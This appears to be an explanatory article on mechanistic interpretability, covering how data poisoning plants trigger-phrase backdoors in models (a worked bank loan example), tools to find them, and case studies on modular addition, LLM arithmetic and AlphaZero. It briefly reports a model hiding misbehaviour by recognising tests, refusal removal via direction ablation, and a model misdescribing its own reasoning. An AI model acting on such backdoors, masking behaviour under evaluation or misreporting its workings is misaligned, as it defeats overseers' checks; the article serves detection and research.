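# Reverse-engineering trained neural networks to find hidden Trojans and recover how they work

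## Why look inside a trained network

A neural network is a computer program that works by multiplying and adding a very large set of numbers. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a person, sets those numbers by adjusting them until the program does well on examples. The result is a working system, such as a spam filter or a chatbot, with no written account of how it works. Post-hoc interpretation is the attempt to explain such a network after training, as opposed to building it to be understandable from the start. In its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to recover the network's computation from the numbers inside it.

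### How training arrives at a rule nobody wrote

The adjustable numbers, called weights, connect simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. It then passes the resulting number, called its activation, to the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input.

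Training usually begins with random weights. The procedure runs an example through the network and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then uses calculus to find the gradient, which gives how much the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. It moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to its gradient, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the step size. The procedure repeats these steps a great many times with fresh examples.

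That training loop doesn't specify how the network should solve the task. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, then "has the outline of a cow" and "is mostly green" give much the same loss, and nothing in the procedure favors the rule a person would have wanted. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, starts from the same fact that networks learn their capabilities without anyone designing them.

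Nearly all language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the standard architecture in *Speech and Language Processing*. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list, computes something and adds the result back in.

Two kinds of component, attention and feedforward layers, write to the residual stream. Attention moves information between tokens by taking a weighted average over other positions, with weights that depend on the content. In an example from lecture slides at Rose-Hulman (2024), the model draws heavily on the word "animal" when computing its representation of "it", which refers to the animal. Feedforward layers work on one token's list of numbers at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the final list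 into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine what comes next. Because layers communicate through the residual stream, researchers most often read or alter a model's activations there.

### A Trojan, and why tests miss it

A Trojan is a hidden behaviour in a network that a particular input sets off. Many papers call it a backdoor.

Suppose a bank buys a language model to sort loan applications into "approve" and "refer to a clerk". Somebody with access to the training data has added a few hundred applications that contain the words "seven quiet green lanterns", all labelled "approve". The model learns to sort ordinary applications, but it also learns to approve applications that contain the phrase. The phrase is the trigger, and approval is the target behaviour. If the attacker adds the phrase to 100 applications that should go to a clerk and the model approves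 98 of them, the attack success rate is 98%. On applications without the phrase, the model does as well as one trained without the attacker's data, so the bank's acceptance tests don't reveal the problem.

The bank could not realistically find the phrase by testing every possibility. If its model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the phrase is five tokens long, there are 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible strings. Testing a billion a second would take about a million years, and one more token would multiply the time by 32,000. This also assumes that the tester knows the trigger's length and would recognise the target behaviour.

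This calculation somewhat overstates the difficulty of finding a trigger by testing. A one-token trigger takes only 32,000 tries. A Trojan may also respond to inexact matches. If any string with four of the five tokens in the right places activates it, about 160,000 strings will work, and random guessing at the same unrealistic speed should find one in six or seven years. But a trigger can also be a date, a topic, or some combination of conditions that no list of strings covers.

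Ordinary sampling also cannot rule out failures on inputs that an attacker deliberately chooses. If a million randomly drawn applications produce no failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million, but only for applications drawn the same way. Sharkey and colleagues make the general point that a finite set of tests cannot guarantee how a network behaves on inputs outside it. The weights must contain whatever recognises the trigger even when the trigger is absent, so an inspector has something to look for, although theorems limit what any search can guarantee.

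### What the inspectors are after

Besides finding Trojans, another reason to look inside a network is to learn from it, since it may have found a good method that people do not know or did not expect. Sharkey and colleagues discuss this as "microscope AI", which means training a network on a subject and then studying the network to learn about that subject. The best-known small-scale example is a small network that learned modular addition.

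Other researchers want to find natural Trojans, which are weaknesses that work much like Trojans but that nobody planted. The cow detector that relies on grass has one, since a patch of green will set it off. The bank's model could easily have one too, if a harmless footer happened to appear on most of the applications that clerks approved in the past.

Planted Trojans are harder in one respect, because an opponent may have worked to hide them. They also require a more complete explanation of the network. Explaining a tenth of what a network does can be enough for someone who wants to learn a chess idea from it, but even nine tenths is not enough to certify the bank's model if the trigger could be in the rest.

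### The tools

Single units, or neurons, are often hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of many units. In a layer with n units, at most n directions can be at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have units.

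A toy model that Bereska and Gavves describe shows this trade-off. It compresses a list of features x into a shorter list, h = Wx, then tries to rebuild the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and b is a correction. With five features and two units, the five feature directions can be spread evenly around a circle. If one feature is on at strength 1, reading along the five directions gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A correction of −0.31 removes the false readings and leaves 0.69 for the true one, which is good enough. But if two features that are not neighbours are on, both are lost and the output shows only the feature between them, which was off. So superposition works well when features are rarely on together. A trigger phrase is extremely rare in text, so a network could plausibly store one this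 way, without a dedicated neuron that would reveal it.

A linear probe is the simplest tool for reading a feature. A researcher collects activations from inputs with and without some property, then fits a direction w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for one group and low for the other. Researchers usually evaluate such a detector by its ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ROC-AUC doesn't account for how rare positive cases are. If one application in 10,000 carries a trigger, a probe that catches every trigger but also flags 1% of clean applications raises about a hundred false alarms for each real trigger. A probe also needs labelled examples, so the researcher must already know what to look for.

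Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the basic design, it turns a list of activations h into a much longer list z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), in which most entries are zero, then uses z to compute an approximation of h, ĥ = W₂z + b₂. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σz, which is the approximation error plus a penalty that pushes the entries of z toward zero. Each column of W₂ is a candidate feature, and researchers guess its meaning from the inputs that activate it.

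The copy is never exact, and Sharkey and colleagues count its errors among the method's open problems. Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on these autoencoders, and its interpretability team gave the work a lukewarm assessment in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had expected probes built on dictionary features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It still finds the method useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model has learned any facts about the person or thing under discussion.

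Probes and dictionaries find only correlations. Suppose the bank's attacker put the lantern phrase only into very formal letters. A probe trained to detect the phrase might detect formality instead and still score very well on data from the same source. Even a probe that detects the phrase itself shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

To show that part of a network causes a behaviour, researchers have to change that part and observe the effect. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a component, for instance by fixing its activation at zero or at its average, and see which behaviour changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. They might run the bank's model on a letter with the trigger and on the same letter without it, then repeat the clean run with one activation copied from the triggered run. If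 the verdict flips to "approve", that activation was sufficient, on that letter, to cause the target behaviour. Copying the clean activation into the triggered run tests whether it was necessary. With enough of these tests, researchers can trace a circuit, a connected part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation.

Causal claims of this kind are useful because experiments can prove them wrong. Google DeepMind gives the example of the claim that a language model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations. If that is true, removing the direction should make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and anyone with access to the weights can test this. The results still need careful interpretation. When an experimenter disables one component, others may compensate, an effect called self-repair, and the component then looks unused when it was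 not. An experimenter can also overestimate a component's importance by setting its activation to exactly zero, because that value may never occur in normal use and the network may break for that reason alone.

The gradient can also be used to change the input instead of the weights. With the weights held fixed, the input x is adjusted to increase some quantity s, measured inside the network or at its output: x ← x + η·∂s/∂x. If s is the activation of a single unit in an image network, this produces an image that excites the unit. If s is a suspicious output, the method is called trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that has the same effect on a suspect network as a trigger would. The method suits pixels because they can change by tiny amounts. Tokens are discrete, so for text the gradient can only suggest which substitutions to try. A successful search does not prove that there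 was an attacker, because it may have found a natural Trojan.

### Is it worth doing?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts and hospitals should avoid opaque models rather than try to explain them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she points out that an explanation that matched a model on every input would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when.

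An explanation can even match the outputs and misdescribe the reasons. Her case is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race at all, except in so far as race correlates with age and criminal history. (This is the trouble with correlations again, in a setting where it matters a good deal.)

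Rudin also offers an alternative to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, roughly 73% of forms will contain at least one error. A list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest equally well. Rudin says she has not yet come across a high-stakes application that requires a complete black box, and where a short list of rules works well enough, her position is hard to dispute. Trojans strengthen her case, because anyone reading the list could see a planted fourth rule.

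But her best evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, and nobody has built a chatbot from a few readable rules. Google DeepMind's team sees some progress on models that are interpretable by design but no sign that they will become cheap enough for the most capable systems. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) describes a compromise, small language models that Gao's group at OpenAI trained from scratch with sparse connections. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each to account for one simple behaviour of an ordinary model. In the sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons account for behaviours of similar difficulty. Gao admits that the comparison is awkward, because his group built new models rather than explaining old ones.

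Rudin's argument about faithfulness applies mainly to methods that use a second model to imitate the first from outside. Mechanistic explanations describe the parts of the original network, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, argues that how well such an explanation fits its network is a well-defined question. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook partly agree with Rudin. They think that explaining a system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires understanding the whole, but their remedy is more mechanistic interpretability. These arguments don't resolve the problem of the missing tenth.

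Another criticism targets the mechanistic branch. In April 2025 Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for more of this research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* and hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A month later Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the goal was probably a mistake. They argue that large networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following molecules. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what they do, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job. A summary can keep the broad patterns but will lose the odd cases, where the danger tends to be.

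Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results. One popular method marked the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, but a 2020 study found that the marked images barely changed when whole layers of the network were set to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried another set of sentences. A DeepMind team worked for months to find the components behind one task in a model with 70 billion parameters, but their account fit less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would prefer to work from the top down, by finding patterns across many units that track broad traits such as honesty and adjusting those patterns directly.

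Their compression argument is weaker when the question is narrow, because finding the part of the bank's model that responds to lanterns doesn't require a paragraph summarising the whole model. Their point about odd cases is stronger. A trigger is an odd case by construction, so a method that keeps only the broad patterns is likely to miss it.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) addresses sceptical claims of this kind one at a time. He argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He names improvements that came from looking inside networks, including a record-setting image classifier in 2013. But in August 2025 he wrote that he still had no success story for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o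 began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt; as far as the public knows, the fix did not involve analysing circuits. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would for now rely mostly on adversarial testing, and invest in interpretability for when those tests stop working.

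Anthropic's alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a misbehaviour rate of 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. According to Google DeepMind, a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. This was a success for looking inside a network, and it used the sort of approach Hendrycks and Hiscott had recommended, since the direction came from one pair of contrasting prompts and the team was far from having a full account of the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this method.

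In *Pragmatic Vision*, Google DeepMind's team gives up complete reverse engineering as its goal. It now asks each project to prove its value on a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real problem, such as recovering a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model. The team recommends starting with the simplest method and using a complicated one only after the simple ones fail. It still considers complete reverse engineering one bet among several, but lists the obstacles: superposition, self-repair, persistent errors in sparse autoencoders, and models that now work through long chains of steps with outside tools.

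Gao wants to keep pursuing a full understanding of networks. He compares the pragmatic style to debugging a program by printing out a value here and there, which can mislead for a long time, whereas a proper debugger exposes a dozen wrong assumptions at once. A fix that works for unknown reasons may also stop working without warning. He acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding that the field can think of. A commenter on his essay raised a problem that more effort may not solve. The commenter argued that to be certain of the answer to even one question about a model, a person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in it spoils the answer. The bank faces this problem directly, because it wants to know whether the model contains hidden structure.

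Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking whether the description is true, and they find unsolved problems at every stage. Neurons make poor parts because of superposition. The entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may be better, but they describe activations more than the computation that produced them. Checking is hard because nobody knows the right answer for most networks, so a wrong explanation that sounds good can go undetected for years. Trojans that researchers plant themselves are an exception, because the researchers know the trigger and can check whether a method finds it.

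## A small network that learned modular addition

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, then worked out from its weights how it did so. The network had learned a method based on trigonometry, which nobody had programmed into it.

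### The training run

The network received inputs of the form "a b =", with a and b between 0 and 112, and had to output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network had a single layer, with four attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel) and 512 neurons in the feedforward part. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing.

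They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps helping to reduce the loss. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training questions.

The network soon answered every training question correctly but failed most of the test questions, so it had memorised the answers. Then, at around epoch 10,000, its test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of late, sudden generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking. Somebody who stopped the run at epoch 5,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

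### The method inside

The network first looks up a learned list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each input. Nanda and colleagues examined how the value at each position in the list changes as the input runs from 0 to 112. Any such run of 113 values is a constant plus a mixture of waves at 56 frequencies, where the wave with frequency k completes k full cycles over the range. A Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave. Random values would contain all 56 in similar amounts, but in the trained network only six had substantial strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of just five: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

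Waves suit this task because a wave that completes a whole number of cycles in 113 steps repeats every 113 steps, just as sums modulo 113 do. A wave with k cycles has frequency w_k = 2πk/p, where p = 113. The pair cos(w_k·a), sin(w_k·a) gives the position of a point on a circle at angle w_k·a. Adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles, and sums that differ by 113 give the same point.

The network holds the coordinates of these points rather than the angles, so it can't add the angles directly. Let θ = w_k·a and φ = w_k·b, so that the sum sits at the angle θ + φ = w_k(a+b). The network can get the coordinates of that point by multiplying, using two identities from school trigonometry:

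cos(θ + φ) = cos θ · cos φ − sin θ · sin φ

sin(θ + φ) = sin θ · cos φ + cos θ · sin φ

The attention and feedforward parts compute these products. The output weights then compare the result with every candidate answer c. They contain the fixed values cos(w_k·c) and sin(w_k·c), and a third identity combines them with what the network has just computed:

cos(w_k(a+b))·cos(w_k·c) + sin(w_k(a+b))·sin(w_k·c) = cos(w_k(a+b−c))

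This equals 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 for every other c. The network computes a weighted sum of these values across its five frequencies and outputs the c with the highest total.

A smaller case makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so the right answer is 8 − 7 = 1. For k = 1, the number 3 sits at the point (−0.90, 0.43) on the circle and 5 sits at (−0.22, −0.97). The first two identities give (0.62, 0.78) for the sum, which is exactly where the number 1 sits. The scores for the seven candidates are:

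| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. The second frequency places other numbers next to the right answer, so it gives high scores to different wrong answers. Adding the two frequencies' scores widens the margin to 2 against 0.40.

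With 113 numbers on the circle, the crowding is much worse. Any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, so a little noise could put that answer above the right one. If the network's five frequencies had equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

### Checking the account

Nanda and colleagues tested each stage, because finding waves in the weights doesn't prove that the network computes with them. A sum of five cosines, each with one fitted weight, explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the feedforward part, a formula made of products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of each neuron's variance.

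Ablation gave stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. The output weights read from only ten directions in the feedforward activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Deleting everything outside those ten directions halved the loss. Deleting the ten directions instead raised it from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing at random among the 113 answers.

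The improvements from damaging the network suggest that what the explanation leaves out was mostly noise. But the loss was already almost zero, so a 50% or 70% drop changes very little in practice. The rise in loss to 5.27 is much more informative.

Nanda and colleagues describe this as fully reverse engineering the algorithm, but the evidence for one step is weaker than for the others. They showed that the neurons contain the products of sines and cosines and that the output depends on them. Their evidence for how attention and the neurons produce those products is that a formula fits most of the neurons well, though about 15% fit less well. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), a later paper on language models, says that Nanda's group was unable to isolate the trigonometric step. The gap is harmless for this network because anybody can run all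 12,769 questions and confirm that there are no hidden exceptions.

### What happened before the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to find when it had appeared in earlier saved copies of the network. Restricted loss measures performance using only the five key frequencies in the output scores, so it falls as the trigonometric method improves. Excluded loss measures performance on the training questions with those five frequencies removed. The removal should spoil answers that come from the trigonometric method but not memorised answers, which draw on a broad mixture of frequencies.

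Until about epoch 1,400, the network only memorised the training examples. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, ordinary training and test loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was switching from memorised answers to computed ones on the questions it already got right. Test accuracy jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the computed ones.

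Weight decay probably drives the whole process, because the trigonometric method solves every problem with smaller weights than memorising the answers requires. The networks never generalised without weight decay or similar regularisation. When there was enough training data, training and test loss fell together, so generalisation was not delayed.

A later paper, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), supports the idea that the method is there early. Researchers trained simpler networks, without attention, on data with so many wrong labels that the networks scored 0.40%. They then read the positions of the waves from the weights and used them to build idealised networks, which scored 95.8%.

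So accuracy on a test set can stay flat for thousands of epochs while a new ability forms inside a network. Detecting this in a larger model would be useful, but the two measures don't provide an early warning, because computing them requires the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the finished network. They acknowledge that they can't predict when test accuracy will jump.

### The same task, another algorithm

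A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the learned method depends on details of the network. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the method above, which the researchers named the Clock. Others placed the numbers on circles in the same way but combined them by a different method, the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm begins by averaging the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint between a and b lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or directly opposite, so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network works out which line the midpoint lies on, and therefore which pair of opposite pizza slices contains it. This means doubling the angle, and Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Ordinary neurons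 can easily compute absolute values, since |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), while multiplying two inputs is hard without attention.

The shortcut has a cost. The Pizza's score for candidate c is

|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

which is the Clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. The Clock with k = 1 gives the right answer a score of 1 in all three cases, but the Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. Points on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Other frequencies help here too: with k = 2, the score for 2 + 6 is 0.90.

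That extra factor lets researchers tell the two methods apart. Zhong and colleagues fixed a network's attention at a constant and isolated one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, against 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 32.8% of sums right using one circle and failed completely at certain differences between a and b. It got 91.4% right using three circles.

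Next they varied the strength of attention smoothly, from constant to normal. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza and those with strong attention mostly learned the Clock, with a sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary moved toward stronger attention. Some networks near the boundary may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

Many networks fitted neither description. By Zhong and colleagues' strict standard, only 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6% of their four-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. The rest placed them along lines or on looping three-dimensional curves, and still added correctly. Zhong and colleagues left those methods for later study.

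According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), McCracken and colleagues claimed in 2026 that transformers and simpler networks all carry out one abstract algorithm for modular addition, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder method, which recovers a number from several pieces of partial information about it. If so, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm. An inspector would still have to examine each network separately, because two networks with the same training data and perfect scores can work differently inside and so be weakest on different inputs.

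### Turning an explanation into a proof

An ablation shows how a network behaves on average with the unexplained parts removed. A stricter test is to assume the worst about those parts and see what the explanation can still guarantee. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on an even simpler task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

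Attention puts about 3.4 times more weight on a number than on the number one below it, so the largest usually dominates, and the network copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this description of the mechanism to write computer-assisted proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Wherever the description left something out, they assumed the worst values that part could take.

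Testing all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, also counts as a proof and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues then used the network's structure to show that it must answer a sequence correctly if it correctly answers certain simpler sequences, each with at most three distinct numbers. This proof needed only 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy on average. A still shorter proof, which used the full description of the mechanism, took 2²¹ operations, but the guarantee fell to 70.2%.

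The guarantee measures how good the explanation is. In the explanation, for example, attention depends only on the size of each number. That is nearly true, and the proofs were tighter for the networks in which it was closer to the truth. This helps address the complaint that a plausible but wrong explanation can go unnoticed.

The drop to 70.2% shows why the approach is difficult. The researchers have to assume that small deviations from the description combine in the worst possible way, unless they can prove otherwise. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices behind the attention scores separately, the actual errors were small, but the combined worst case was so bad that the guarantee became worthless. Their network had only one layer, and a deep network would have many more places for errors to build up.

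Even the 95.3% guarantee leaves room for errors on almost 800,000 of the 17 million inputs, far too many to rule out a Trojan.

### Turning a network into a program

Nanda's analysis took a lot of manual work. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process for a different kind of network, the recurrent network, with a method called MIPS that produces Python code. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a short list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next.

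MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler but equivalent form and checks whether the hidden states fall into tight clusters. If the clusters form a regular grid, it treats them as whole numbers, and if the number of clusters is a power of two, it can treat them as bits. The network then amounts to a set of lookup tables, and MIPS looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce them.

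In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which encoded two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. The resulting program was the ripple-carry adder that engineers use in circuits. Michaud and colleagues then used a program-verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, all of which the networks had learned perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, working from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. A correct program can still be hard to read. Without the simplifying step, the code for adding the last five numbers in a list was full of constants such as 190 and 483, whereas the simplified code stored five numbers and added them.

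MIPS recovered a program for keeping a running total modulo 3, but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8. Michaud and colleagues attribute its failures in general to noisy hidden states and to networks that compute with continuous quantities instead of discrete ones. If the recurrent networks also placed numbers around a circle, that might explain some of the failures on modular addition, since five evenly spaced points on a circle don't fit on any regular grid. Human researchers could recognise a circle because they weren't limited to shapes listed in advance.

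### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock in three of them, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, each with six to eight billion weights. They tested the models on the 10,000 sums a + b with both numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

Decimal notation wraps round even though ordinary addition doesn't, since the last digit repeats every ten numbers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's activations for different numbers, they found strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10. They added a wave that repeats every 100 and a straight line that grows with the number. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so they describe each number as a point on a helix with several circles.

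In the sum 36 + 59, for example, 36 sits at 216° on the circle with period 10 and 59 sits at 324°, because each unit is 36°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where every number ending in 5 sits. The circle with period 100 gives a position near 95, and the line separates 95 from 195.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the helix position for a different first number while the model worked on a sum. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21. Copying the complete activation raised it by 8.34, so nine fitted quantities produced most of the effect of the several thousand numbers in the activation. Using the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised the score by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, which suggests that the original fit was not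 just flexible enough to match anything.

They also traced the stages in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, numbered from 0. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together at the last token. Feedforward parts in layers 14 to 18 compute the sum's position on the helix, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

This is good evidence that the model represents numbers on a helix, and weaker evidence for the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the multiplication of sines and cosines in GPT-J, and the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation. They also cite Nikankin and colleagues (2024), who concluded instead that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb in individual neurons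 rather than a single algorithm.

Anthropic's findings on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku are closer to the rival account. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) breaks the model's activations into features and traces which ones influenced its answer to 36 + 59. It finds two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other computes the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

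The two accounts overlap, because a last digit is a position on the circle with period 10 and a rough size is a position on the line. They differ on whether the model rotates points or looks up entries in a memorised table. Part of this difference may come from the methods used. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a smooth curve by fitting smooth curves, while a method that looks for separate features tends to divide a circle into pieces such as "ends in 5". None of these studies settles the question by applying both methods to the same model.

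When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The traced features showed no sign of this method. Claude had learned to explain addition from text written by people, and had learned to do addition separately, so its explanation did not reveal how it had reached the answer.

The "6 plus 9" feature was also active on text with no explicit sum, such as citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the model predicted that year by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998, as expected if the model was adding. Nanda's network did nothing except add, so an explanation of its addition covered the whole network. In Claude, other mechanisms must first detect that a citation or a table of measurements calls for addition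 and select the numbers to add. Anthropic's researchers leave those mechanisms to future work.

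## Chess ideas extracted from AlphaZero

The addition network used mathematics that people already knew. Reverse-engineering a chess program is more likely to reveal something new, because programs have been stronger than the best human players since the 1990s. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses the network repeatedly to explore what might follow each move. Training adjusts the network to predict the move the search chooses and the game's final result.

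### Human concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that people already use (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). They took many of their definitions of these ideas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for concepts such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), and wrote another 116 themselves.

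"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" trained linear probes for each chess concept on up to 100,000 positions from human games. It probed every layer of the network, using copies saved over a million training steps. For comparison, it also tried to predict each concept from the raw board and from a network with random weights.

Probes detected many concepts poorly until about step 32,000, 3% of the way through training, and then improved quickly. Their accuracy rose through the network's first ten or so layers and then levelled off.

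McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result from a weighted sum of Stockfish's concepts. Material, the total value of the pieces, had a clear weight after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility had one only after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially from step 32,000. When the researchers used piece counts alone, the weights settled close to the conventional piece values by step 128,000. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, the network went from rating all opening moves about equally to strongly preferring the standard ones.

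As a separate check, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, studied games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He did this before seeing the other results. The copy from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the copy from step 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of material. He thought the next improvements came mainly from king safety, which matches the order found in the probes and weights.

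The order in which AlphaZero learned basic concepts did not determine the details of its play. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four training runs put around 90% of the probability on one reply, and the other two put more than 85% on the other reply.

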